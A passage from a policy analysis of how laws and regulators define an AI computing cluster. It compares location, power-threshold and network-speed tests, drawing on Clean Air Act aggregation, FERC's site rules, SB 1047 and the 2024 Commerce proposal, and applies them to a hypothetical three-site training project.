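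Counting buildings together can also help a company. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny AI data centres a tax break called bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment sooner. An AI data centre is a structure "or group of such structures" of which at least 20 per cent is used for AI, and the bill sets no limit on the distance between them. If a company has one AI building and five ordinary ones of the same size, the AI building's share of the group is about 17 per cent, so the company would want the tax authorities to assess all six together. The bill doesn't specify whether the 20 per cent refers to floor space, electricity or equipment.

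Epoch AI uses different boundaries for its two databases. In its database of AI data centres, a data centre is one or more buildings near each other that share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart, and they "may or may not be networked together". In its database of GPU clusters, the chips have to be on "a continuous campus without significant physical separation". Sites A and B are 8 km apart, so they could be one data centre in the first database but would be two clusters in the second.

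Loose definitions like these are good enough for research, because an analyst can judge unusual cases as they come up. But a company about to spend billions of dollars needs to know whether its sites will count as one cluster before it starts building.

### Laws that measure a site by its power

Many recent bills combine a location test with a threshold in megawatts. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, updated in November 2026, explains that a site's power supply limits how much computing it can do. The thresholds in the bills it lists range from 20 megawatts in the Moratorium Act to 100 in the RECLAIM Act. Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt to permits for data centres above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it, according to NCEL's *Data Centers Policy Options* (2026).

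The conversion used for Site A in the previous section gives power needs of about 84 megawatts for Site A, 70 for Site B and 42 for Site C. All three are above a 20-megawatt threshold, and A and B are also above a 50-megawatt one. None reaches 100 megawatts alone, but A and B together need 154. So for X, whether A and B are in the same place matters only at the 100-megawatt threshold.

Florida's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) sets a location test. The governor approved it in May, according to the Florida Senate's page on the bill. The act requires special electricity terms for customers whose expected peak load, measured as the highest average over any 15 minutes, is at least 50 megawatts "at a single location". It counts each customer's locations separately, but combines the loads of different customers who share a location under a colocation agreement, which lets them house their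 equipment in the same facility. A customer also may not split the load at one location into smaller connections to stay below the threshold.

This boundary suits the act's purpose. The legislature found that very large loads in one place impose a disproportionate risk on other electricity customers, who could end up paying for new power lines. That risk is much the same whether the 50 megawatts serve one company or five. A rule about AI training would need almost the opposite approach, counting one company's distant sites together if they worked on the same model and counting unrelated tenants separately even if they shared a building.

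The Florida act doesn't define "single location". FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold* suggests the wording may matter to lawyers who structure projects with several entities, buildings, parcels or phases.

In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set much lower thresholds. It would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of power for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs, according to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported that the bill reached the House of Lords in June 2026, and Paulley, of the law firm Gowling WLG, still described it as pending in September.

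The definition of a place matters less when thresholds are low, because a company would have to split its equipment among more buildings to stay under them. Site A has about 76 megawatts of computing equipment, so X would need 77 buildings to keep each one under 1 megawatt. Under the 10-megawatt threshold for a company's own data centres, eight would be enough. The policy paper describes a data centre as a physical structure with a data hall and supporting infrastructure, including electricity and cooling. If the eight buildings shared a substation and a cooling plant, the regulator, Ofcom, would have grounds to treat them as one data centre. The drawback of a low threshold is that it also covers many small data centres that have little to do with advanced AI.

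Legislators also have to decide which supporting equipment belongs to a site. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* includes cooling and backup generators only if they are at the facility and dedicated to its computers. A power plant next door that also served the town would not be part of the data centre.

The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, from June 2026, does not define an AI data centre or a campus, and it takes its definition of "data centre" from a regulation on energy statistics. Countries where companies are adding data-centre capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", considering the size of the area and of the facilities that could fit there. Projects inside a zone would get faster permits, so companies would want to be within its boundary, whereas they have a reason to stay outside the boundary of a reporting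 duty or a moratorium.

### The three sites under each definition

The table compares the main definitions, using 16-bit precision for thresholds in operations per second.

| Definition | Do A and B count together? | Result for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, default | No | No cluster reaches 10²⁰ |
| Preserving American Dominance Act, narrow reading | Probably not | No data centre reaches 10²⁰ |
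| Preserving American Dominance Act, broad reading | Yes, and C joins them | One data centre of 140,000 H100s |
| Moratorium Act | Only if "connected" covers their link and they share an owner or operator | Covered even if separate, if they have liquid cooling or dense racks |
| Florida act | No | A and B are above 50 megawatts, C is below |
| Epoch AI, data centres | Yes, if they share a hardware owner or operator | One of 110,000 H100s, one of 30,000 |
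| Epoch AI, GPU clusters | No | Three separate clusters |

Site C is 900 km from the other sites, too far to count as part of the same cluster under any definition based on location, even though it is training the same model. It counts only under the broad reading of the 2024 bill, which in effect tests whether the sites are networked.

### Advantages of a location test

A regulator can locate a data centre from satellite images and permits, without the company's help, but satellite images cannot show whether two data centres are training the same model.

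Inspection powers are easier to write for premises than for workloads. Under the British bill, Ofcom could enter a data centre, examine the infrastructure and interview staff. The Moratorium Act would let the US Secretary of Energy conduct inspections and issue subpoenas. Both would let officials inspect a particular site. If a law defined the cluster by its workload, officials would first have to prove which buildings were taking part, perhaps using records kept inside them.

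A location test also suits duties that must be carried out at a particular place. Guards and fences protect everything on a site, whoever owns it, and a fire or power failure can affect every tenant in a building. A rule on physical security can therefore treat a shared building as one facility even if its tenants' machines never exchange data.

Buildings also change slowly. A company can move a training run to another site overnight, but a new hall takes months to build and usually needs permits. A developer can therefore find out early whether a law will apply, and the regulator has time to prepare.

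### Where location gives the wrong answer

Suppose a company wanted 110,000 chips on one campus, but the utility could supply only 84 megawatts there, so the company put the rest of the chips 8 km away. Under Executive Order 14110, it would have had no cluster to report. A competitor that could get 154 megawatts at one site would have had to report the same number of chips, even if the two companies were training similar models.

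A company could also split its hardware across sites on purpose. A second site needs its own land, grid connection and staff, plus a fast link to the first, so hardly any company would build one to avoid filing a quarterly report. But getting around a cap on the size of each facility could be worth the expense.

The test can also overcount. A colocation building might hold 110,000 H100s that belong to forty companies, none of which could train a very large model with its own chips. A rule based only on location would treat the building as one cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. The network condition in Executive Order 14110 could have prevented this if the tenants' machines had no fast connection to each other.

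A fixed distance limit would settle whether two sites are close enough to count as one cluster, but it would create other problems. If the limit were 10 km, a company could build its second site 11 km away at little extra cost. The law would also have to specify whether to measure between fences or between buildings, which could matter on a campus several kilometres long.

A distance limit is harder to apply to three or more sites. Suppose X built another site, D, 8 km beyond Site B and 16 km from Site A. If each site only has to be within 10 km of the next, all three count together, and a long enough chain of sites could stretch across a state and still count as one cluster. If every site has to be within 10 km of every other, B could be grouped with A or with D, but not with both. Grouping B with A would make a cluster of 110,000 chips and leave D separate, while grouping B with D would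 leave A separate with 60,000 chips. The rule would have to specify which grouping to use.

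## How air-pollution and electricity law join separate sites

Since 1980, US regulators have had rules for deciding when neighbouring factories, power stations or wind farms count as a single facility. Companies have much the same reason to split these projects as they would to split a cluster of AI chips, because a project below a threshold can avoid a demanding permit or qualify for a valuable privilege. Officials applying the Clean Air Act judge each case on its facts, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity, relies more on measured distances.

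### The Clean Air Act's test for a single source

A company needs a special permit before it builds a "major" source of air pollution. To get the permit, it has to install strict pollution controls and go through a public process. A source is major if it could emit more than a set number of tons of a pollutant per year, which depends on the pollutant and on how clean the local air is. A smaller source can get a "minor" permit, which is quicker and cheaper.

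The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds together the emissions from separate pieces of equipment only if they meet three conditions:

- They belong to the same industrial group, meaning that they share a two-digit code in an official list of industries.
- They stand on "contiguous or adjacent" properties.
- The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.

The EPA wrote this test after a federal court told it to combine industrial activities based on factors such as proximity and ownership. The agency thought those two conditions alone would join too many activities that people ordinarily regard as separate. To approximate a "common sense notion of a plant", it considered also requiring the activities to be functionally related. It decided this would be too subjective and would involve officials in "numerous, fine-grained analyses", so it chose the industrial codes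 instead.

The codes are hard to apply when one business exists only to serve another, such as a power plant that supplies a single factory. The environmental law group Earthjustice quotes the EPA's 1980 explanation that one classification covers "both primary and support facilities", even if their codes differ. A power plant that supplies only a data centre could therefore take the data centre's code.

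### Whether "adjacent" means near or linked

The EPA set no maximum distance in 1980, and its staff soon began to consider functional links when deciding whether two properties were adjacent. In 1981 they treated two General Motors operations a mile apart as one because a dedicated railway connected them and they shared a production line. They later did the same for a brewery and a site six miles away that was integral to its operation, and for a pump station and a plant 21.5 miles away. But they treated two petrol terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate because the terminals had no functional relationship.

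The Sixth Circuit rejected this approach in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012). Summit owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, about a hundred wells that supplied it, and the pipelines between them. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and other people owned the land in between. The plant alone could emit slightly less than the threshold of 100 tons of regulated pollutants a year, and adding any one well would have taken it over. The EPA had decided that the plant and wells were a single source because they were "truly interrelated".

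The EPA's lawyers argued that closeness depends on purpose, since a mile is a short distance to drive but a long way to throw a softball. The judges held, by two votes to one, that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance. The purpose of two facilities might explain why a company connected them, but it had no bearing on whether they were adjacent. The court sent the case back for the EPA to decide whether the wells were physically close enough to count as adjacent.

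Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. She thought the EPA had considered distance and had used the functional relationship only to decide whether a given distance counted as close. She also pointed out that dedicated pipelines physically joined the wells to the plant. A regulator could make a similar argument for treating two data centres joined by a private cable as adjacent.

The majority was also struck by how long the decision had taken. Summit and the EPA had worked on it for nearly five years, with at least 25 conference calls and "a small mountain of paper", even though the pipelines and wells had not moved.

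The EPA at first followed the ruling only in the states under the Sixth Circuit's jurisdiction. Another federal appeals court struck down that policy in 2014 because it conflicted with the EPA's own regulations on national consistency. In *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (2019), Anne Idsal, the acting head of the EPA's air office, then interpreted "adjacent" to mean physically close for every industry except oil and gas. She said properties separated by a road or similar strip of land could still be adjacent, but declined to set a fixed distance. Under a separate rule, oil and gas sites are adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment.

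States with their own approved permit programmes don't have to follow Idsal's reading. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, follows it but has added distance guidelines. According to National Law Review's *What Data Center Developers Need to Know* (2025), state officials generally treat data centres as adjacent if their property boundaries are less than an eighth of a mile (200 metres) apart, and as separate if they are a quarter of a mile (400 metres) or more apart. They judge distances in between case by case. The guidelines don't have the force of regulation, but a developer can check the distances on a map before buying land.

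### Control over a neighbour's equipment

The EPA narrowed the meaning of common control in 2018, in a letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and Meadowbrook Energy, a separate company that planned to process the landfill's gas. Under the letter, one company controls another if it can dictate decisions that affect which pollution rules apply to the other company, or whether the other company complies with them. Meadowbrook's dependence on the landfill for gas was not enough to establish common control.

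Before 2018, officials followed a broader approach from a 1995 letter. They presumed that a company operating on another's land was under the landowner's control, though the company could rebut this by explaining the relationship. The 2018 reading makes it easier for two firms to count as separate, even if neither would have built its half of the project without the other.

### Data centres and their power plants

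This matters to data centres because many can't get a grid connection soon enough, so they arrange for their own power plants. If a data centre's backup generators and its power plant count as one source, their combined emissions may be high enough to require a major permit. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* calls such aggregation a critical issue for these projects. The EPA has gathered its guidance on a web page for data centre developers. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* says the page partly explains how to keep nearby sites under common control from being counted together.

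North Carolina's environment department issued two permits for an Amazon data centre in August 2026. Amazon controls 588 emergency backup engines, while the utility Duke Energy controls 57 temporary engines that will power the data centre until it joins the grid (NCDEQ, 2026). The department decided that different companies controlled the two sets of engines, which served different purposes at different times. It also thought a combined permit could allow higher emissions overall.

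Duke's engines will stand on Amazon's land, and the permit requires all their power to go to Amazon. Yet in the draft permit that S&P Global described, state officials grouped the engines with Duke's gas-fired power plant across the road. Common control mattered more than who owned the land or used the electricity. The NCLCV (2026), a conservation group, urged the state to refuse both permits.

There is less room for dispute when one company controls everything. For example, a draft permit from the South Carolina Department of Environmental Services describes a computing centre, 24 gas generators and 11 proposed turbines as one facility that provides its own power.

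The biggest test of the rule for data centres is a lawsuit that environmental groups brought in Texas on 21 September 2026 (Environmental Integrity Project, *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio*, 2026). The data centre company Vantage has two campuses in San Antonio, and the power company VoltaGrid is supplying them with 423 megawatts of gas-fired generation. Texas officials gave the companies four minor permits, two for each campus, with one covering the backup generators and the other the power plant.

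The table's figures are for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, in tons per year. They come from the legal notice that the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) sent before the lawsuit.

| Equipment | Limit in the permit | Groups' own calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive, backup generators | 99.8 | 2,018 |
| Omicron Drive, power plant | 49.97 | 1,430 |
| Omicron Drive, combined | 149.8 | 3,447 |
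| Rogers Road, backup generators | 99.5 | 1,525 |
| Rogers Road, power plant | 38.7 | 643 |
| Rogers Road, combined | 138.2 | 2,168 |

San Antonio's threshold for nitrogen oxides fell from 100 tons to 50 in July 2024, when the EPA downgraded the area's air quality rating. The backup generators' emissions are just below the old threshold, and the Omicron Drive power plant's are just below the new one. The groups expect the companies to argue that the old threshold applies because construction began in 2023. Each campus's emissions exceed both thresholds if its generators and power plant count together.

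The groups argue that they should, because the equipment is on the same or neighbouring land, each power plant exists only to support a data centre, and the companies call their arrangement a partnership. Control is harder to prove under the EPA's 2018 reading, since a partnership agreement doesn't necessarily let either company dictate how the other runs its engines.

The groups could also win without combining anything, because by their own calculation every row in the table is far above the threshold. They say the permits contain no enforceable limits on operation, so they assume that the gas engines run all year and the backup generators run for 876 hours. Combining sites could also be unnecessary in a dispute about AI chips, because Site A alone exceeds 10²⁰ operations per second if a regulator counts 8-bit operations.

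The groups combine equipment only within each campus. They don't claim the two campuses are one source, even though the same two companies developed both in the same city.

### FERC's one-mile and ten-mile rule

Under a 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, utilities must buy electricity from certain small power producers, such as solar and wind farms. To qualify, a producer and any other facilities "located at the same site" can have a combined capacity of at most 80 megawatts. Congress left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to decide what counts as the same site.

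FERC originally counted facilities together if they were within a mile of each other, used the same energy resource and had the same or affiliated owners. It treated facilities more than a mile apart as separate. In 2012 FERC refused to consider a Wyoming group's claim that two neighbouring wind farms were one project, because they were more than a mile apart. A federal appeals court dismissed the challenge the next year because the group lacked standing to sue. Utilities complained that developers were dividing large projects into pieces just over a mile apart.

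FERC replaced the single distance with three bands in Order 872 (2020). They apply only to affiliated facilities that use the same energy resource.

| Distance between facilities | Treatment |
|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site, with no exception for evidence that they are separate |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Presumed separate, but others can challenge this |
| Ten miles or more | Separate, with no possibility of challenge |

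In the middle band, FERC applies a rebuttable presumption, an assumption that holds unless someone produces enough evidence against it. FERC considers physical evidence, such as whether the facilities share control systems, access roads, land leases, transformers or a connection to the grid. It also considers whether they have the same operator, lenders or customer, and whether the same company built them within 12 months. No single factor is decisive, and FERC gives the factors no fixed weights.

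A developer can certify its own project and must list affiliated facilities less than ten miles away. Any interested party then has 30 days to protest. If the protester presents enough evidence to cast real doubt on the certification, the developer must show that its project qualifies. The certification stays in force unless FERC revokes it.

The solar industry's trade association challenged the order in court. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the new rule on sites because Congress had expressly left the definition to FERC. The judges also found that FERC should have assessed the order's environmental effects, but left the order in force. In *Summit*, by contrast, the EPA lost because it had chosen a word with an ordinary meaning and then stretched it beyond that meaning. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same freedom as FERC by explicitly letting it define a site.

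FERC's rule also solves the problem of a chain of sites, because each facility has its own total and officials never have to divide the chain into groups. Suppose Site D, the extra site 8 km beyond Site B, had 40,000 H100-equivalents. With a 10 km limit, A's total would be 110,000 (A and B), B's would be 150,000 (all three) and D's would be 90,000 (B and D). At a threshold of 101,000, A and B would be covered and D would not.

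### Sites A and B under both rules

Suppose Company X's Sites A and B both have diesel backup generators. The sites are in the same industrial group, so whether they form one source under the Clean Air Act depends on the distance between them and who controls them.

Virginia generally treats data centres as separate if they are a quarter of a mile apart, and these sites are five miles apart. Idsal's reading sets no fixed distance, but sites with five miles of other people's land between them would be hard to call neighbours. Before *Summit*, the EPA might have joined them because of their 10-terabit link, as it joined the brewery to a site even further away. It is also unclear whether X controls site B, because it owns half of the joint venture there but someone else may decide when the generators run. Officials would not need to find out, since the distance alone is enough to keep the sites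 separate.

FERC's rule covers power producers, so it doesn't apply to A and B. If Congress copied it for AI chips, replacing megawatts with operations per second, the two sites would fall in the middle band. X's half share would make the joint venture an affiliate, because FERC requires only a 10 per cent voting stake. The sites would be presumed separate, so X would have no cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second unless someone successfully challenged that presumption.

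A challenger could point to the fast link, much as a protester at FERC might point to a shared grid connection. The challenger could strengthen the case by showing that the sites had the same operator, that X was the only user of both, or that contractors had built them within a year of each other. Joint financing would be weaker evidence, since fund Y has a stake in B but not in A. If the challenge succeeded, A and B would count together and exceed the threshold.

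Nobody could challenge treating Site C as separate, because it is 900 km away and the ten-mile limit would make evidence about the shared training run irrelevant. Site C would also fail the Clean Air Act's test, however closely X controlled the work there.

### Fixed distances and the burden of proof

Fixed distances make decisions easy and predictable, but companies also learn exactly how far apart to build to have their sites counted separately. Case-by-case tests are harder to plan around and can take years. FERC's middle band is a reasonable compromise because it limits detailed inquiries to cases where the answer is in doubt. It also makes splitting a project more expensive, since a developer who wants certainty has to put the second wind farm ten miles away instead of just over one.

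How regulators measure the distance between sites affects how easily a company can manipulate it. Virginia measures between property boundaries, so a company could increase the distance by selling a strip of land. However, the state may reconsider its decision if boundaries or ownership change. FERC measures between the nearest pieces of generating equipment, which are harder to move.

In a close case, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. FERC's presumption favours the developer, but the utility that has to buy the power has a reason to object and knows a lot about the grid connection. An AI company's neighbours would rarely know the speed of a private cable, and its competitors would not know which model it was training. An AI rule could make up for this lack of outside knowledge by requiring the company to report its affiliated sites and the links between them. It could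 also presume that such sites form one cluster unless the company proves otherwise. If A and B were separate, X could prove it fairly easily from its network records.

Even with a good test, challengers need to know that a project exists. In Georgia, a resident's photographs led the state to discover that VoltaGrid was installing generators without a permit beside a data centre. *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026) reports that local groups wanted officials to put VoltaGrid's 33 gas generators and the data centre's 37 backup generators under one major permit. The groups began investigating after the state posted a public notice. The EPA has proposed letting states decide whether to require such notices for minor permits.

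Companies can also split a project over time. The Texas Tribune reports that developers of the Stargate campus in Abilene first used minor permits to build 10 gas turbines and 62 backup generators. They now want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Virginia can add up phases of construction over five years when deciding whether a project needs a minor-source permit. A similar period for AI chips would stop a company from treating each new hall as a separate project, though a rule that counts all the chips installed on the site would do this more simply.

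None of these tests requires officials to prove that a company meant to evade the law. FERC's 12-month factor counts against a developer whether it divided the project to stay under 80 megawatts or because it ran out of land. The same approach makes sense for AI chips, since a company could truthfully say that it built a second site because the first had run out of power. However, Idsal warned of possible evasion when a company relied on being a single source, such as to offset an emissions increase at one plant with a reduction at another, and later asked for separate treatment. An AI company might likewise tell investors that its sites form one giant supercomputer but describe them to a regulator as several small ones.

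### Pollution and power are local

The Clean Air Act's thresholds vary by location because the damage from pollution depends on where it is emitted. A ton of nitrogen oxides matters more in San Antonio, which already has too much smog, than in a city with clean air. Engines 900 km apart have little combined effect on any one neighbourhood, but chips that far apart can train the same model, and its abilities don't depend on where the chips are.

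Electricity travels long distances over the grid, but neighbouring wind farms save money by sharing a substation, roads and maintenance crews. Moving one of them ten miles away would mean giving up some of those savings. Data centres also save money by sharing equipment, but if X moved Site B from 8 km to 17 km from Site A, just past FERC's ten-mile limit, signals between them would take only about 0.05 milliseconds longer each way. That delay would hardly affect the training run, and under FERC's limit no one could challenge the claim that the two sites are separate.

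The functional relationship between sites, which the EPA found too difficult to assess in 1980, often matters most for computing. It is also harder to observe than in *Summit*, where officials could trace pipelines from the wells to the plant. X could train one model across A and B on Monday and run unrelated jobs at each site on Tuesday without moving any machines.

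## Network connection as the test

Under a network test, chips at different sites count together if links above a stated speed connect them, however far apart they are. The reasoning is that training one model requires chips to exchange a great deal of data, so only sites with a fast link could work as one machine. The link is also more permanent than the jobs running at each site, which can change overnight. US lawmakers and officials wrote the test into several proposals in 2024 and 2025, although researchers had by then begun to train models over much slower links.

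### From links to clusters

The US texts use the phrase "transitively connected", which means that machines count together if a chain of fast links joins them. They use this wording because few servers in a data centre are cabled directly to each other. Each server connects to a switch, the switches connect to further switches, and data may cross several of them. Under a rule that counted only direct links between servers, hardly any servers would count as a cluster.

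This diagram shows four machines, with the speed of each link in gigabits per second:

```
1 ---400--- 2 ---400--- 3 ---50--- 4
```

With a threshold of 100 gigabits per second, an official would disregard the 50-gigabit link to machine 4 and check which machines could still reach each other. Machines 1, 2 and 3 would count as one cluster because 1 and 3 are connected through 2, and machine 4 would count separately. If the owner upgraded machine 4's link to 150 gigabits per second, it would join the cluster.

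The same method applies to whole buildings. A company that upgrades the cable between two halls of 60,000 chips each turns two clusters into one of 120,000 without adding any chips. Indirect routes also count, so two halls with no direct cable between them are one cluster if both have fast links to a third hall.

A chain of links can also run much further than lawmakers intend. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025). That is 2,000 times a threshold of 100 gigabits per second. If such cables count, a cloud company's data centres on two continents may all be one cluster. In the three-site project, the cloud company Z probably has fast links from Site C to its other data centres. The chain from A through B to C would then extend to those data centres, and the cluster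 would include machines Company X has never rented.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 defined a cluster by its network connections. Under the proposed text (Federal Register, 2024), machines formed one cluster if data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second "transitively connected" them. The cluster's theoretical maximum also had to exceed 10²⁰ operations per second.

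The bureau had made two changes to the default definition in Executive Order 14110, without explaining either. It dropped the condition that the machines had to be in a single data centre, which could bring in more chips, and raised the link speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which could exclude some. A typical AI cluster would still have met the higher threshold, since each chip in Nvidia's H100 server has a 400-gigabit port.

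US citizens, residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, would have had to notify the bureau in any quarter in which they acquired, developed or came into possession of such a cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Because a cable can turn two sites into one cluster, a plan to link two existing data centres might have required notification. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau's list of topics was mostly about AI models and did not mention networks, so a company would largely have judged for itself whether its links made two sites one cluster.

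The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. These figures suggest that it did not intend to count every fast link on the public internet. If such links had counted, anyone with a well-connected server might have possessed part of a giant cluster, and far more than 15 companies would have had to report.

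The Bureau of Industry and Security had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and none appears to have followed. A later administration could revive the proposal without a new law, because the Defense Production Act still lets the government collect information from industry, and an older executive order passes that power to the Commerce Department.

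### SB 1047 and the bills that copied it

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) dropped the single-data-centre condition two weeks before the Commerce Department did. It kept the executive order's network speed of 100 gigabits per second and computing capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

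The bill put duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster and had a customer using enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this mainly meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks each time a customer came back for that much computing
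- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

An operator that broke these rules would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for the first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the amount of computing that made a model "covered". The bill didn't let the agency change the definition of a cluster, so only the legislature could have changed the 100-gigabit threshold.

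The bill assumed that each cluster had an operator, which is more likely to be true of one building than of several. If long-distance cables count, X's three sites form one cluster of 1.39 × 10²⁰ operations per second under this definition. X runs Site A, Z runs Site C, and it is unclear who runs Site B. Z could argue that it operates only Site C, which is too small to be a cluster at 3.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The attorney general could reply that Z operates part of a larger cluster, and the bill had no rule for settling the dispute.

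Even if Z operated a cluster, it would have had to decide whether X was renting enough to train a covered model. At full speed, Site C's 30,000 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a one-month lease would fall short of the threshold and a two-month lease would exceed it. Z would know nothing about the work X was doing at the other two sites.

In 2025, two state bills copied the definition of a cluster. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) also copied most of the operator's duties but halved the penalties. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Innovation Trust Fund* (2025) did much the same, except that the state's commerce secretary would decide which models were covered, based on factors such as computing power, cost and risk. A North Carolina operator therefore could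 not have worked out from the bill alone how much computing a customer had to use before the checks applied. The bill went to the state senate's rules committee in March 2025.

In October 2025, a committee of the Massachusetts Legislature replaced its bill with a new draft that does not define a cluster or impose duties on operators. The draft instead imposes duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is over $500 million. A developer's duties do not depend on how many sites it uses or how fast the links between them are.

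### Which links count, and how to measure them

None of these texts defines "data center networking". Engineers usually use the term for the switches and cables inside a data centre, and call links between buildings "data centre interconnect". If the term has that meaning here, long-distance fibre never counts, and removing the single-data-centre condition made little difference.

The drafting history supports a broader reading. Executive Order 14110 required machines to be in one data centre and to have data-centre networking. If the networking phrase already implied a single building, the other condition was redundant. The drafters presumably removed that condition to cover more than one building. The preamble to the Commerce proposal also refers simply to "networking", although the draft rule has the longer phrase. A legislature could settle the matter by adding "including links between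 data centres", or by excluding those links.

It is also unclear how to measure the speed of a link, because a pair of optical fibres carries many channels, each on its own wavelength of light. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels per pair, at 800 gigabits per second each. X's 10-terabit link between A and B would need 13 such channels, while the 200-gigabit link to C could be one channel or two channels of 100. If each channel counts as a separate link, two channels of exactly 100 gigabits do not meet a condition of "over 100", and neither would fifty, even though they would carry 5 terabits per second in total.

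The table shows how the definitions apply to X's project, assuming 800-gigabit channels between A and B and two 100-gigabit channels between B and C.

| What counts as a link | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Any cable, at its total speed | A, B and C together: 140,000 chips | A and B together: 110,000 chips; C separate |
| Any cable, with each channel measured separately | A and B together; C separate | A and B together; C separate |
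| Only links inside a data centre | Three separate clusters | Three separate clusters |

Whenever Sites A and B count together, X has a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. The change from 100 to 300 gigabits per second affects only Site C, and only if an official measures the cable's total speed.

The test would give a different result if it measured the speed available to each server. Site C has 3,750 eight-chip servers sharing the 200-gigabit link, so each gets about 53 megabits per second. That is slightly less than the 60 megabits that Epoch AI gives as a typical upload speed for a home internet connection. A 100-gigabit threshold makes sense inside a data centre, where each server has its own ports, but it is much less meaningful for a cable that thousands of servers share.

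The speed of a fibre link can also change after an inspection, because a company can often raise it by replacing the equipment at each end, without digging up the cable. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that big companies could join data centres across the United States using the large amount of unused cable, called dark fibre. If a rule considers only the current speed, X could run a link at 90 gigabits per second until the day it starts training. But almost any fibre link would count under a rule that considers the highest possible speed, since a single pair can carry about 51 terabits per second on Epoch AI's assumptions.

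### How several sites train one model

Whether a network test makes sense depends on how much data the sites have to exchange. The simplest way to share a training run between sites is data parallelism, which works as follows:

1. Each site holds a complete copy of the model.
2. The sites divide a batch of training data in proportion to their capacity. A would take 43 per cent, B 36 per cent and C 21 per cent.
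3. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, which is a list with one number for every parameter (the model's internal numbers). Each number indicates which way to change that parameter, and how strongly.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every site makes the same change to its copy of the model, and they all start on the next batch.

For X's trillion-parameter model, each gradient is 16 terabits, so one transfer takes 1.6 seconds between A and B (16 ÷ 10) and 80 seconds between B and C (16 ÷ 0.2).

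Those times matter only relative to the time the chips spend calculating. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each batch has 63 million tokens, the largest batch size used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the chips run at 30 per cent of their top speed. All three sites together would then need about 9 seconds of calculation per batch, while A and B alone would need 11.6.

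If the chips wait for each transfer to finish, Sites A and B take about 13 seconds per batch. With Site C included, a batch takes 89 seconds. Adding Site C's 30,000 chips therefore makes the training run almost seven times slower, so X would do better to leave them out.

Almost all of the 80-second delay comes from the link's limited capacity. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a signal from C covers the 900 km in about 4.5 milliseconds.

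For ordinary data parallelism, the premise of the network test is correct, but the thresholds are too low for links between sites. X would need a link to C of about 1,760 gigabits per second to send a full gradient in the time it takes to process a batch. A threshold of 100 gigabits per second would count C as part of the cluster even though C would be useless for this kind of training.

### Multi-site training in practice

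Leading companies already train individual models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI describes how Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several nearby buildings. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* adds that Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. Kryś and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained in several data centres. The companies have not published how far apart those data centres are, so it is hard to say whether a location test would have treated them as one facility.

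In May 2025, the chip company Nvidia tested the method by training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart, slightly further than Site C is from Site A. Microsoft plans to connect its largest AI data centres, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, in a network built for training across regions.

Epoch AI also designed a much larger hypothetical network of 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power between them. A 4,800 km fibre network would join the sites, which would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites would process a batch in about 5 seconds and exchange gradients in about 0.22 seconds, so training would take at most 5 per cent longer than at a single site, or five extra days in a 100-day run.

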